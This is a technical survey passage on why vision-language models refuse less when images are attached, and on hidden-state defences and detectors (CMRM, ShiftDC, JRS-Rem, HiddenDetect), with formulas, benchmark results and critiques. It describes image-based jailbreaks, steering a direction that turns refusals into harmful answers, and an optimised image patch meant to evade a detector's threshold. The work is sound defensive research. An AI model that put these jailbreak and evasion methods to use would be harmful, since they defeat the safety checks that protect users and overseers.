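Better evidence comes from changing the hidden state. Liu and colleagues' method, CMRM (Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation), starts from the assumption that an image adds useful visual information and also an unwanted shift, which a blank image would cause too. If h_o is the hidden state with the original image, h_c the state with a blank or otherwise meaningless image, h_t the text-only state and h* the state without the unwanted shift, then

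h_o = h* + α(h_c − h_t), and therefore h* = h_o + α(h_t − h_c).

The number α sets how much of the shift to remove. With α = 1 and a blank image as input, h_o equals h_c, so the formula returns the text-only state. With a photograph as input, the formula should preserve the information about what the photograph shows.

CMRM corrects the last-token state at every layer. One variant computes h_t − h_c separately for each prompt. The other uses one fixed vector per layer, the first principal component of these differences over a sample of prompts. This is an odd choice, because ordinary PCA subtracts the average before looking for directions. The component then describes how the shift varies between prompts, and it can miss the average shift altogether. (The paper's final formula also subtracts the vector where the derivation adds it. This is probably a misprint, since a plot of the corrected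 states shows them moving towards the text-only ones.)

Both variants worked well on VLSafe. With the original photos, the unsafe rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 61.5% to 5.4% with the fixed vector and to 3.2% with the per-prompt one. For LLaVA-1.5-13B it fell from 31.8% to 5.0% and 0.8%, and for ShareGPT4V from 57.1% to 1.9% and 1.5%. Scores on two general benchmarks fell by at most 2.2 points. Liu and colleagues also found that a vector computed from VLSafe alone reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate on the text jailbreaks to 6.1%. Correcting only layers 5 to 24 worked less well than correcting all 32 and left 16.9% of that model's VLSafe answers unsafe.

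So the shift, or something close to it, contributes to the lost refusals. But CMRM seems to do more than undo the effect of the image. With the per-prompt correction, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 4.6% of the text jailbreaks, well below its 12.7% with no image. A correction that only undid the image's effect should have left the rate near 12.7%.

One published example suggests that the correction may sometimes make answers safe by confusing the model rather than getting it to refuse. Asked how to injure people while skiing, the uncorrected model recommends reckless manoeuvres. With the per-prompt correction at α = 0.7, it declines and explains why. At α = 1, the setting Liu and colleagues recommend for the fixed vector, it replies that it is not sure what the user means. Liu and colleagues did not test a random vector of the same length, which produced about a third of the effect in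 Ball and colleagues' text-only experiment.

### Images and perceived safety

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, studied how the shift affects the model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests. They took 160 harmful instructions from MM-SafetyBench, leaving out the scenarios about politics and professional advice, and used all three of the benchmark's image types for each. The 160 harmless instructions came from LLaVA's training data, with matching image types. For the text-only versions, they replaced each image with a caption written by the VLM itself.

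Zou and colleagues trained linear probes on the last-token states of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B to tell harmful from harmless inputs. In the middle layers, probes trained and tested on the text versions of the inputs were right about 90% of the time. Probes trained and tested on the image versions were right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The text probes were about 60% accurate on image inputs, and most of their errors were harmful inputs classed as safe. They classed about 70% of the harmful inputs as safe, along with about 95% of the harmless ones.

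One explanation is that images distort the model's perception of safety, so it underestimates the danger of a harmful request that comes with an image and never starts to refuse. Wei and colleagues argue instead that the model detects the harm but fails to refuse.

The probe results are suggestive, but each can be explained without a change in the model's own judgement. If an image adds roughly the same vector to every hidden state, and that vector happens to point toward the safe side of a probe trained on text, the probe will class more inputs as safe even if the model's judgement has not changed. The 65% figure avoids this problem because those probes were trained on image inputs. However, they were trained on only 128 instructions of each kind in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and could have missed a real difference.

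Zou and colleagues also plot the layer-15 states. Most image inputs, including harmful ones, fall on the safe side of a line between harmful and harmless text. The plot adds little evidence because it uses t-SNE, which keeps near neighbours close together but distorts larger distances and directions. A straight line in the plot therefore does not correspond to a flat boundary in the hidden-state space.

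To connect the shift with successful attacks, they defined a safety direction s, the mean state of harmless text inputs minus that of harmful ones. For several groups of harmful inputs, they computed the average shift from the caption version to the image version and its cosine similarity with s. The similarity was above 0.7 for successful attacks and below 0.2 for failed ones. Harmful requests paired with a blank image also had a positive similarity, and some of them succeeded.

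Zou and colleagues call this a clear positive correlation between the shift towards "safe" and attack success. They give no correlation coefficient, and one would mean little with only four groups, two of which have success rates of 100% and 0% by definition. The result does show that successful and failed attacks shift differently on average.

That difference might not come from perception, though. Zhao and colleagues found that last-token states in text-only models cluster by whether the model is about to refuse. If VLMs work the same way, the last-token states of harmful requests that the model answers would move towards those of harmless requests because the model is about to answer both, even when it has detected the harm.

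### Splitting the shift in two

CMRM removes the whole blank-image shift. Zou and colleagues' method, ShiftDC (Activation Shift Disentanglement and Calibration), removes only the part that lies along the safety direction. Let m be the shift for one input, its image state minus its caption state. The aim is to write

m = a s + r, with r · s = 0,

where a s is the safety-relevant part and r is everything else. Taking the dot product with s on both sides eliminates r and leaves m · s = a‖s‖², so

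a = (m · s) / ‖s‖² and r = m − a s.

ShiftDC subtracts the safety-relevant part from the image state:

ĥ = h_image − a s = h_caption + r.

Because r is perpendicular to s, ĥ · s equals h_caption · s. The corrected state therefore has the same position along the safety direction as the caption version, and keeps the rest of the image's contribution.

The four-point example from earlier shows how ShiftDC and CMRM differ. Its harmless points have first coordinate 1 and its harmful points 3, so s = (1, 0) − (3, 0) = (−2, 0). Suppose a harmful request lies at (3, 1) as text and at (1.5, 6) with its image. Then m = (−1.5, 5) and a = 3/4, so the safety-relevant part of m is (−1.5, 0). ShiftDC subtracts this part from the state with the image, giving (3, 6), which restores the first coordinate to its text-only value and leaves the second unchanged. Suppose also that a blank image would move the text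 state to (2, 5). CMRM with α = 1 then adds (3, 1) − (2, 5) = (1, −4) to the state with the original image, giving (2.5, 2), which changes both coordinates.

The table shows ShiftDC's attack success rates on LLaVA-1.5-7B, in per cent. An attack counts as a success if the answer lacks a refusal phrase. For comparison, Zou and colleagues ran a simplified version of ECSO, an earlier defence by Gou and colleagues. The simplified version only replaces the image with the caption.

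| Attack | No defence | Caption instead of image | ShiftDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench, generated picture | 45.4 | 40.3 | 38.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench, drawn phrase | 69.3 | 43.0 | 39.7 |
| MM-SafetyBench, picture and phrase | 70.5 | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| Illegal-activity scenario only, picture and phrase | 78.3 | 12.4 | 7.2 |
| FigStep | 62.4 | 9.7 | 8.5 |

The MM-SafetyBench averages stay near 40% because they include the scenarios about professional advice, where the model answers nearly everything with or without a defence. On clearly harmful requests, both ShiftDC and the caption alone work much better, which makes sense because ShiftDC copies the caption's position along the safety direction. ShiftDC's main advantage over captions is that the model still receives the image. On MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability, the model scored 30.5 with no defence, 30.4 with ShiftDC and 25.4 with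 captions.

With ShiftDC, the model has to write a caption for every input before it can answer. The method works best when the correction starts in the middle layers, and worst when it covers all 32. CMRM showed the opposite pattern. Zou and colleagues suggest that early layers do not yet represent safety as a clear direction, which would be a problem for a method that relies on one.

The best support for the perception account comes from another test, in which Zou and colleagues asked the VLMs whether each request was harmful. ShiftDC raised accuracy on image inputs to about the level for text and increased false alarms on harmless inputs by at most 1.6 points. In a similar test by Zhao and colleagues on a text-only model, the harmfulness direction had this kind of effect, but the refusal direction did not. ShiftDC's safety direction thus appears to carry some information about harm, not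 only about whether the model will refuse.

### What the captions change

In this dataset, replacing an image with a caption also puts the harmful content into words, although the replacement was meant to change only the form of the input. The image inputs are implicitly harmful, such as "How to make this product?" next to a picture of a bomb, and the caption adds the word "bomb". Wei and colleagues' objection to implicit inputs therefore also applies here. A difference between the two hidden states may come from the wording rather than the image.

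The wording of a request can by itself make a large difference to the hidden states. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) pairs the same unsafe image with harmful and neutral wordings of the same request. In the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the two versions are close together in general meaning but clearly separated along a refusal axis. Part of the effect that Zou and colleagues attribute to the image is therefore probably due to the wording.

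Their own success rates also fit poorly with the idea that any image makes a request look safer. Without a defence, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 49.2% of the plain text questions and 45.4% of those with a generated picture. For malware requests, the rate fell from 59.6% to 18.8% with the picture. The large increases came from images with words drawn in them.

CMRM's data do not have this problem, because the harmful request is in the text of all five versions. The data show that an image can weaken refusal even when the text contains the whole request. But Liu and colleagues did not compare harmful with harmless inputs, so the data cannot show whether the model misjudges the request or recognises the harm and answers anyway.

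### Newer models

Refusals fell much more in the CMRM experiments than they do in most newer models. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten VLMs on 472 directly harmful requests. Adding a blank image changed the refusal rate by less than 4 percentage points in seven of the models. The rate fell by 5.5 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and by 7.4 in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, and rose by 10 in Qwen3-VL-2B. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on the text.

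Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, reject that conclusion. They added 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky, which left more room for refusal rates to rise. A blank image clearly changed the overall tendency to refuse in 17 of 22 settings (17 models, some with reasoning both on and off), making ten stricter and seven looser. Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate on the harmless requests rose from 40% to 74%.

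Adding an image lowered refusals of harmful requests from 62% to 29% in one version of LLaVA-1.5-7B. It raised them from 87% to 95% in another version, whose training included safety examples with images. The effect of an image seems to depend on how developers trained the model, and attaching an image encoder to a language model need not reduce refusals.

If images made harmful requests look harmless, as the perception account holds, models should become worse at choosing which requests to refuse. Zhang and colleagues measured this ability separately from the overall tendency to refuse. It got clearly worse in 8 of the 22 settings, improved in 3 and did not clearly change in the other 11. Usually the image raised or lowered the model's overall tendency to refuse, much as safety prompts did in Zheng and colleagues' text-only experiment.

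In most settings the image came after the request, so it could not affect the hidden states of the request's words. Refusal still changed clearly in 14 of these 19 settings. In those 14, the image must affect refusal later, when the model combines the request with the image and begins to answer.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the image-induced shift directly in Qwen3-VL-8B. They adapted a method from *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026), which re-tested simplified versions of the CMRM and ShiftDC directions. They averaged the shift caused by a blank image at layer 18 and added it to 100 harmless text-only requests. Refusals rose from 44 to 65, compared with 39 for a random vector of the same length. When the same requests included the image, subtracting the shift reduced refusals from 81 to 64,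 compared with 79 for a random vector. The shift at this one token accounts for about half of the image's effect. In this model, however, it points towards refusal, so a correction like CMRM's would make the model refuse less.

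## Jailbreaks in which the model recognises the harm

According to the perception account, a VLM answers a harmful request because the image makes the request seem harmless. Wei and colleagues instead propose the recognise-but-fail-to-refuse hypothesis, in which the model recognises the harm but still doesn't refuse. They base it on explicitly harmful inputs because implicit ones have altered wording and pictures that the model may not understand. An image still has a large effect when the text states the harm outright. For example, adding a blank image raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate on HADES by 28 percentage points.

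### Three groups of hidden states

Wei and colleagues ran 7,290 harmful inputs from HADES and MM-SafetyBench, and 3,000 benign ones from LLaVA's training data, through LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B. They sorted the harmful inputs into those the model refused and those it answered harmfully (jailbreaks). In a PCA plot of the last-token states at layer 19 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first component separates benign from harmful inputs, whether or not the model refused them, and the second separates refusals from jailbreaks. The jailbreaks therefore do not lie among the benign inputs, as they should if images made harmful requests seem harmless to the model.

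Two checks in the full space are consistent with the plot. First, the jailbreak states have a small cosine distance to their own mean, and the refused and benign states are much further from it. This is weak evidence, because most groups lie closer to their own mean than other groups do. Second, linear probes sorted the states into the three groups almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers. The other two models gave similar results.

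But separate states do not prove recognition. The model computes its first word from the last-token state, so a state that leads to "I'm sorry" must differ by the top layer from one that leads to a list of instructions, whether or not the model recognises the harm. The relevant comparison is between jailbreaks and benign inputs, but these come from different collections. The benign inputs are everyday questions about photographs, while the harmful ones come with generated pictures and drawn keywords. A probe could therefore separate them by the style of the picture or the phrasing of the request. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, a study of a text-only model, warns that a high AUROC on data similar to the training data is often misleading, because a linear direction can pick up superficial wording or structure.

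Zou and colleagues took their benign inputs from the same source, and their probes reached only about 65% on inputs with images. They also put the benign questions into images to match the harmful ones. Their training set was much smaller, and their harmful inputs were implicit. Any of these differences could explain the gap between 65% and near-perfect, so the two probe results together don't favour either account.

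### Warnings inside harmful answers

Wei and colleagues also find evidence in the answers. In one example, LLaVA-1.5-7B gives six steps for hacking into a device and then adds that hacking is illegal. Using a keyword search, they found such warnings in a substantial share of the harmful answers to HADES, MM-SafetyBench and RedTeam2K, a collection of 2,000 harmful text prompts. They also found them in answers to implicitly harmful inputs, which the perception account should explain best.

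The search probably overcounts safety warnings, because its keywords include "please note that", "always ensure that" and "it is essential to" as well as "illegal" and "unethical". It would count the hacking answer's advice that "it is essential to cover your tracks" as a warning.

In the hacking example, the real warning comes after the instructions. By then the model has processed its own harmful answer, which may be easier to recognise as harmful than the prompt was. The warning shows that the model had recognised the harm by the end of the answer, but not necessarily when it started answering.

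### The jailbreak direction

To isolate the part of the image-induced shift that leads to a jailbreak, Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak direction at each layer,

d = (μ_jail − μ_ref) / ‖μ_jail − μ_ref‖,

where μ_jail is the mean last-token state of successful jailbreaks and μ_ref that of refused harmful inputs. Both groups are harmful, so the direction should mostly leave out the difference between harmful and benign requests. If Δh is the shift from the same text without the image, its component along the direction is

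s = Δh · d,

and the normalised value s / ‖Δh‖ is the cosine similarity between the shift and the direction. Their defence, JRS-Rem, applies the correction

ĥ = h − s d, if s / ‖Δh‖ > 0.2,

and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. It does this at each layer, for the last prompt token, before the model writes its first word.

Suppose the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the text-only state is (1, 1) and the state with the image is (3, 2). The shift is (2, 1), and its component along the direction is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. The shift has length √5, or 2.24, so the normalised value is 0.89. This exceeds 0.2, and the corrected state is

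(3, 2) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 0.4).

The text-only state and the corrected state both have a dot product of 1.4 with the direction, so the correction has removed the part of the image's shift that points towards jailbreaks and kept the rest. If the image had instead shifted the state by (2, −1), the shift's component along the direction would be 0.4 and the normalised value 0.18, and JRS-Rem would leave the state unchanged.

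JRS-Rem subtracts in the same way as ShiftDC, but along the jailbreak direction instead of the safety direction. It needs two extra passes over the prompt, which take little time compared with writing an answer, and it doesn't need a caption.

A threshold of 0.2 is well above chance, because in 4,096 dimensions the cosine similarity of two random directions is usually within about 0.03 of zero. Wei and colleagues report typical values above 0.3 for jailbreaks and below 0.1 for benign inputs, but they give no false positive rate. At a value of 0.3, removing the component leaves the shift 95% as long as before, so most of what the image contributed remains, unlike in the two-dimensional example.

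The shift also depends on what the image shows. HADES has five generated pictures for each harmful prompt, and Wei and colleagues ranked them by how closely they matched the text. With the wording held constant, closer matches produced larger shifts along the jailbreak direction and more jailbreaks. Adding noise to the pictures reduced both.

The low values for benign inputs may come more from their text than from their images. When Yin and colleagues attached benign and jailbreak images to the same harmful requests, both kinds of image shifted the hidden state in nearly the same direction.

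### Removing the shift

The table compares JRS-Rem with four other defences on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first four numeric columns give attack success rates in per cent (lower is better). The attacks in the first three use explicit requests with generated pictures, and those in the fourth use neutral texts with a picture and a drawn keyword. The last three columns give scores for general ability (higher is better). ScienceQA contains school science questions, and MME contains yes-or-no questions about images. AdaShield adds a safety instruction to the prompt.

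| Defence | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam2K | HADES, implicit | MM-Vet | ScienceQA | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 80.6 | 39.3 | 67.0 | 32.1 | 64.0 | 1754.9 |
| AdaShield | 28.4 | 32.6 | 23.8 | 35.2 | 27.3 | 39.5 | 1292.3 |
| Caption instead of image | 30.0 | 17.0 | 22.2 | 44.1 | 30.1 | 57.8 | 1505.9 |
| ShiftDC | 67.2 | 44.3 | 33.0 | 60.4 | 30.0 | 64.1 | 1573.0 |
| CMRM | 73.8 | 49.2 | 46.2 | 52.6 | 15.3 | 45.2 | 679.8 |
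| JRS-Rem | 12.2 | 12.6 | 19.0 | 35.3 | 31.6 | 64.0 | 1754.9 |

On HADES, JRS-Rem reduced the success rate from 77.3% to 12.2%, while ShiftDC left it at 67.2% and CMRM at 73.8%. Wei and colleagues estimated the jailbreak direction from 50 jailbreaks and 50 refusals in HADES, and excluded the prompts for these examples from the test. Using a direction estimated from HADES could still have given JRS-Rem an advantage on that collection, but directions from the other two collections worked almost as well. On HADES inputs with a picture and a drawn keyword, the success rates were 13.2% and 13.6% with those directions, compared with 12.4% with the HADES direction.

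The CMRM figures are harder to interpret because they conflict with its developers' own tests, in which the method worked well with little loss of general ability. In the LLaVA comparison, it barely helps on HADES and halves the MM-Vet score. But on ShareGPT4V-7B, it reduced the attack success rate on implicit HADES inputs from 66.8% to 10.8%, close to JRS-Rem's 9.2%. CMRM's performance seems to depend heavily on the model and settings, so the LLaVA comparison probably overstates the difference between CMRM and JRS-Rem.

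JRS-Rem hardly changes the ability scores, partly because it rarely makes a correction on ordinary inputs. Lowering the threshold to 0 reduced the ScienceQA score from 64.0 to 59.3. These benchmarks do not test harmless requests that sound dangerous, which a defence of this kind would be most likely to refuse unnecessarily. Wei and colleagues count an answer as a refusal unless at least two of their three judging methods classify it as harmful, so a confused answer would make the defence look better.

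To test whether the direction affects refusal, the researchers added it to the hidden states of harmful inputs that LLaVA-1.5-7B had refused. This turned 67.7 to 80.1% of the refusals into jailbreaks, depending on how strongly the direction was added, compared with at most 1.6% for a random direction. In the reverse test, removing the component along the direction reduced jailbreaks, while removing a random component of the same size had almost no effect.

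The direction controls refusal in this model, but the result is compatible with both accounts. If the jailbreaks had succeeded because the model underestimated the harm, the difference between jailbreaks and refusals would include a difference in perceived harm, and moving a hidden state along that direction could still switch refusal on or off.

JRS-Rem needs access to the hidden states, and Wei and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 19 billion parameters. It does not cover text-only jailbreaks, because without an image there is no shift to remove. It is also likely to struggle when an image is attached to a text jailbreak that already works, because removing the image's contribution leaves the effect of the text.

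The defence has fewer successful attacks to prevent on newer models. Without a defence, HADES inputs with a picture and a drawn keyword succeeded 84.9% of the time on LLaVA-1.5-7B, but only 11.1% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.4% on Qwen3-VL-8B. JRS-Rem reduced the last two rates to 2.0% and 0.9%.

Wei and colleagues also tried an attack designed to evade the defence. They optimised a patch covering the top quarter of the image to cause a jailbreak while keeping the normalised shift below the threshold. At best it succeeded on 14 of 100 HADES examples, compared with 12 for a patch optimised without regard to the defence. This result is encouraging but covers only one kind of attack on one model.

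### Recognition or refusal

A direct way to distinguish the accounts is to ask the model whether the request is harmful and see how changing the hidden state affects its answer. Zhao and colleagues did this in text-only models, and Zou and colleagues did it in VLMs. Wei and colleagues did not run this test with the jailbreak direction. Zou and colleagues' result supports the perception account, but only for the implicitly harmful inputs they used.

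Indirect evidence suggests that the jailbreak direction mainly concerns refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. Wei and colleagues estimated a separate jailbreak direction from each of HADES's five categories and tested it on the other four. The average success rates were within 1.8 points of those for the original direction. Because these directions transfer so well between categories, they look more like reversed refusal directions than measures of harm.

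For explicitly harmful requests, the behaviour of one LLaVA-1.5-7B version tested by Zhang and colleagues also fits the recognition account. A blank image more than halved its refusals of harmful requests, and it also reduced refusals of harmless but risky-sounding ones from 21% to 5%. Zhang and colleagues measured how well refusals separated the two groups by

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H and F are the shares of harmful and harmless requests that the model refuses, and z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. This value was 1.11 without the image and 1.12 with it. The model refused much less but distinguished the two kinds of request as well as before.

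This is evidence against the idea that images make harmful and harmless requests harder for the model to tell apart. The perception account could still hold if an image makes every request seem somewhat safer, because that would also reduce refusals in both groups and leave d′ unchanged. Zhang and colleagues make no claim about whether the model's judgement of harm changes.

The argument that a jailbroken model still recognises the harm is stronger for models that receive the image after the request, because the image cannot alter the hidden states of the request's words. If vision-language models store the harmfulness signal at the request's last word, as text-only models do, an image that changes whether the model refuses leaves that signal intact. This argument does not apply to LLaVA-1.5, which receives the image first.

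Implicitly harmful inputs are different because the model has to find the harm in the picture. Li and colleagues gave ten VLMs a neutral question paired with harmful images. Refusal rates ranged from 10 to 93% for natural images and from 61 to 100% for harmful text drawn as an image. Models seem to refuse more reliably when they can read the harm as words, and they may well fail to refuse some natural images because they don't recognise the harm.

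JRS-Rem's results on LLaVA-1.5-7B are consistent with this. With the defence in place, attacks using a picture and a drawn keyword still succeeded for 12.4% of explicit HADES requests and 35.3% of implicit ones. If the model has not recognised the harm, removing a block on refusal should not help much. The method may also contribute to the higher rate, because it restores the hidden state's position along the jailbreak direction to that of the neutral text, which contains nothing to refuse. However, the implicit rate fell to 3.6% in InternVL-Chat-19B, so neither explanation applies equally to every model.

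The two accounts can therefore both be right for different inputs. The recognition account fits explicit requests better, and the perception account fits at least some implicit ones.

### Seeing a hazard without judging it unsafe

"Recognising harm" can mean seeing what is in the picture or judging that the request is unsafe. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, distinguished the two using inputs whose image and text are each harmless alone but unsafe together. For example, "Can I cross now?" is safe with an image of a green traffic light and unsafe with a red one. They made 60 pairs of images that differ only in a small edited region, and asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B whether each combination of image and text was safe. A separate question, such as "Is the traffic light red?", tested whether the model had seen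 the edit.

The three models together judged an unsafe image safe in 78 cases. In 61 of these, they answered the question about the edit correctly. They had seen the hazard but had not judged the combination unsafe. This is a third kind of failure, between missing the hazard and recognising the danger without refusing. (The inputs are ordinary questions rather than jailbreaks, and the models had to give a verdict, not decide whether to refuse.)

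To locate the failure, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues copied hidden states from the safe version of an input into the unsafe version and checked which copies changed the model's verdict. The information that determines the verdict is in the image region that differs between the versions in early layers, in the text after the image in middle layers, and in the final token from then on. When a model sees a hazard but misjudges it, this information does not pass from the image to the text. Strengthening the text's attention to the image tokens that pushed the model most towards an "unsafe" verdict corrected 32 of 59 missed hazards, compared with at most 18 for four other methods.

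A last-token state could therefore differ from benign ones because of the content of the input, even if the model has not judged the request dangerous. Wei and colleagues' probes cannot distinguish a response to content from a judgement of danger. For a detector, this distinction matters most with implicit inputs, because a picture of a laptop and a hooded figure can accompany a harmless question as easily as a harmful one.

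## HiddenDetect: reading refusal words from the middle layers

If a jailbroken model still detects the harm in a request, its hidden states might show this before the answer begins. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) looks for such signs by measuring how strongly the middle and later layers favour words like "sorry" and "illegal", even if the model then starts its answer with "Sure". Unlike CMRM, ShiftDC and JRS-Rem, it leaves the hidden states unchanged and only flags suspected attacks.

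### From a word list to a score

Jiang and colleagues gave a VLM harmful image-text pairs, such as a picture of a weapon with the question "How to assemble this?", and made a list of the words common in its refusals. They then applied the logit lens to the last-token state at every layer, looked at the five highest-scoring vocabulary items, and added any that seemed related to refusal to the list. They repeated this until almost no new words appeared.

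The final list has 20 entries, including "sorry", "unfortunately", "shouldn", "illegal", "criminal", "deadly" and "conspiracy". About half describe danger or wrongdoing and would rarely begin a refusal. The list therefore mixes signs that the model is about to refuse with signs that it has detected harmful content. Zhao and colleagues found that these are separate in text-only models. Some words may also just reflect the topic, so a harmless question about a criminal trial could raise the score.

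The list is then written as a refusal vector r, with one entry per vocabulary item: 1 for the listed words and 0 for everything else. This is different from Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, which comes from averaging hidden states and lies in the same space as they do. For a new prompt, the logit lens gives vocabulary scores z_ℓ for the last-token state at each layer ℓ, and the refusal score of that layer is

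F_ℓ = cos(z_ℓ, r) = (z_ℓ · r) / (‖z_ℓ‖ ‖r‖).

Because r contains only ones and zeros, z_ℓ · r is the sum of the scores of the listed words.

If the vocabulary has four words, "sorry", "illegal", "sure" and "step", and only the first two are on the list, then r = (1, 1, 0, 0), with length √2. If a prompt gives the scores (2, 1, 2, 0), the listed words sum to 3 and the score vector has length 3, so the refusal score is 3 / (3√2) = 0.71. A second prompt with scores (0, 1, 2, 2) has a vector of the same length, but its listed words sum to 1, so its refusal score is 0.24. For the first prompt, "sure" scores as high as "sorry", so the model could easily comply despite the high refusal score.

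Cosine similarity is a slightly odd choice here because adding the same number to every vocabulary score changes the cosine but leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged. For example, adding 1 to all four scores of the (0, 1, 2, 2) prompt raises its refusal score from 0.24 to 0.44. Refusal scores can therefore differ between layers partly because the vocabulary scores are higher or lower overall.

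To choose which layers to use, Jiang and colleagues ran six safe and six unsafe prompts through the model. At each layer, they subtracted the mean refusal score of the safe prompts from that of the unsafe ones. They took the difference at the last layer as a baseline and chose the range from the first layer that exceeds it to the last one that does. If the differences over six layers, numbered 0 to 5, were 0.00, 0.02, 0.06, 0.09, 0.05 and 0.03, the range would be layers 2 to 4. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, the range is layers 16 to 29.

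The detector adds up the refusal scores in this range, from layer a to layer b, by the trapezoidal rule,

S = Σ (F_ℓ + F_{ℓ+1}) / 2, for ℓ = a, …, b − 1,

which gives the area under the curve of refusal score against layer. For scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in layers 2 to 4, S is 0.35 + 0.40 = 0.75. This is the same as a plain sum in which the first and last layers count half. If S exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the prompt.

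Jiang and colleagues call the method training-free, which is true in that it fits no weights, but it does use examples of attacks. Two of the six unsafe prompts have a phrase at the bottom of a picture, as in MM-SafetyBench, and another asks the model to fill in a numbered list drawn in an image, as in FigStep. Both formats appear again in the tests, so these attacks were not entirely new to the detector. The advantage is probably small, because the twelve prompts affect only the choice of layers.

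### Layer delay

The refusal scores also suggested why jailbreaks work. Jiang and colleagues compared direct harmful queries with jailbreak versions, both with and without a generated image. The jailbreaks had lower refusal scores across the layers, especially in the early and middle ones, and their scores peaked later, near the final layers. Jailbreaks with a generated image peaked later still. Later peaks were associated with higher attack success rates. The researchers call this correlation strong but don't report a coefficient.

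This is a delay across layers, not across the words of the answer. All of it happens while the model processes the last token of the prompt, before it has written anything. (Token delay, where a safety signal appears only after part of the answer has been written, is a separate finding.)

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model must first use some of its layers to combine the image with the text and work out what the user is really asking, which would leave fewer layers to turn a refusal signal into a refusal. This is plausible, but in their own data, direct queries kept a strong refusal signal when they came with a generated picture. An image alone therefore does not seem to suppress the signal, and it may matter mainly in combination with indirect wording.

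The logit lens often misses information in early layers, so a late peak shows only when refusal words become readable. The model may already represent the harm in earlier layers. The correlation with attack success is also hard to interpret, because a model that is about to comply should have a weak refusal signal anyway. Strengthening the signal in earlier layers and checking whether the attacks fail would test whether the delay causes jailbreaks, but the study did not do this.

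### The original results

The table gives HiddenDetect's AUROC on three VLMs. The last column is the average for GradSafe, the best competing detector, which compares a prompt's gradients with those of known unsafe prompts.

| Model | XSTest | FigTxt | MM-SafetyBench | FigImg | Average | GradSafe average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.846 | 0.922 | 0.798 |
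| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.991 | 0.823 | 0.903 | 0.776 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.910 | 0.764 | 0.826 | 0.721 |

XSTest and FigTxt contain only text. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which sound dangerous, so it is a fairly demanding test of whether a detector responds to harm or just to alarming words. FigTxt has FigStep's requests as typed text and 300 harmless questions, half of them in the same step-by-step format. FigImg contains the FigStep attacks with the request drawn in an image.

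For both image tests, the benign inputs come from MM-Vet, the general benchmark used earlier to measure visual ability. These inputs differ in format from the attacks, so the detector could partly be recognising the attacks' layout. The score of 0.997 on MM-SafetyBench makes this more likely. If the test included all 13 scenarios, the "unsafe" inputs contained many ordinary questions about finance and health, which a harm detector should not separate almost perfectly from benign inputs.

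The tests also count a malicious query as an attack even if the model would have refused it. HiddenDetect should easily detect the queries that the model refuses, because the refusal words are about to appear in the answer. A separate AUROC for successful jailbreaks would have been more useful.

The choice of layers matters a lot for FigStep. In an ablation that used plain sums instead of the trapezoidal rule, the AUROC on FigImg was 0.830 with the chosen layers, 0.640 with all layers, and 0.502 (about chance) with only the remaining layers. On MM-SafetyBench, the corresponding figures were 0.977, 0.960 and 0.750.

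In another ablation, Jiang and colleagues multiplied the weights of layers 16 to 29 in LLaVA by 1.1 or 1.2 and counted how many harmless questions with alarming words the model refused. The number rose from 33 to 47 with the 1.1 multiplier and to 49 with 1.2. Changing these layers affects refusal, but the researchers did not scale any other layers, so the result doesn't show that these layers affect refusal more than others do.

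HiddenDetect also plots FigStep attacks and MM-Vet questions along the refusal vector, layer by layer. The groups overlapped in the early layers and were furthest apart at layers 22 to 24. In the final layer, many malicious queries scored lower than benign ones. This is good evidence for reading earlier layers, since a detector that used only the model's next-word scores would rank those attacks as safer than ordinary questions. It also fits the idea that the middle layers produce a signal in response to the attack, but the signal fails to reach the output. Because the word list is mixed, that signal could be either recognition of harm or the beginning of a refusal.

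### Re-tests

Other groups have since tested HiddenDetect, usually with worse results than the original paper reported. All of them were proposing their own detectors, and researchers tend to put less effort into tuning a competitor's method.

In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) report an AUROC of 0.577 for HiddenDetect on FigStep with LLaVA-1.6-7B, close to chance and far below the original 0.846. On MM-SafetyBench they report 0.827, compared with the original 0.997. Both of their figures are identical to those Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) published in *JailDAM*, so the two papers are almost certainly reporting the same measurements.

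Hua and colleagues, whose own detector scores prompts by their distance from benign and malicious examples, also built a harder test from several sources. Its 1,000 benign inputs come from XSTest, FigTxt and VizWiz, a collection of questions about photographs taken by blind people. Its 900 attacks include text prompts, FigStep images and optimised image perturbations. The table gives HiddenDetect's results in per cent.

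| Model | AUROC | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 90.1 | 79.9 | 16.8 |
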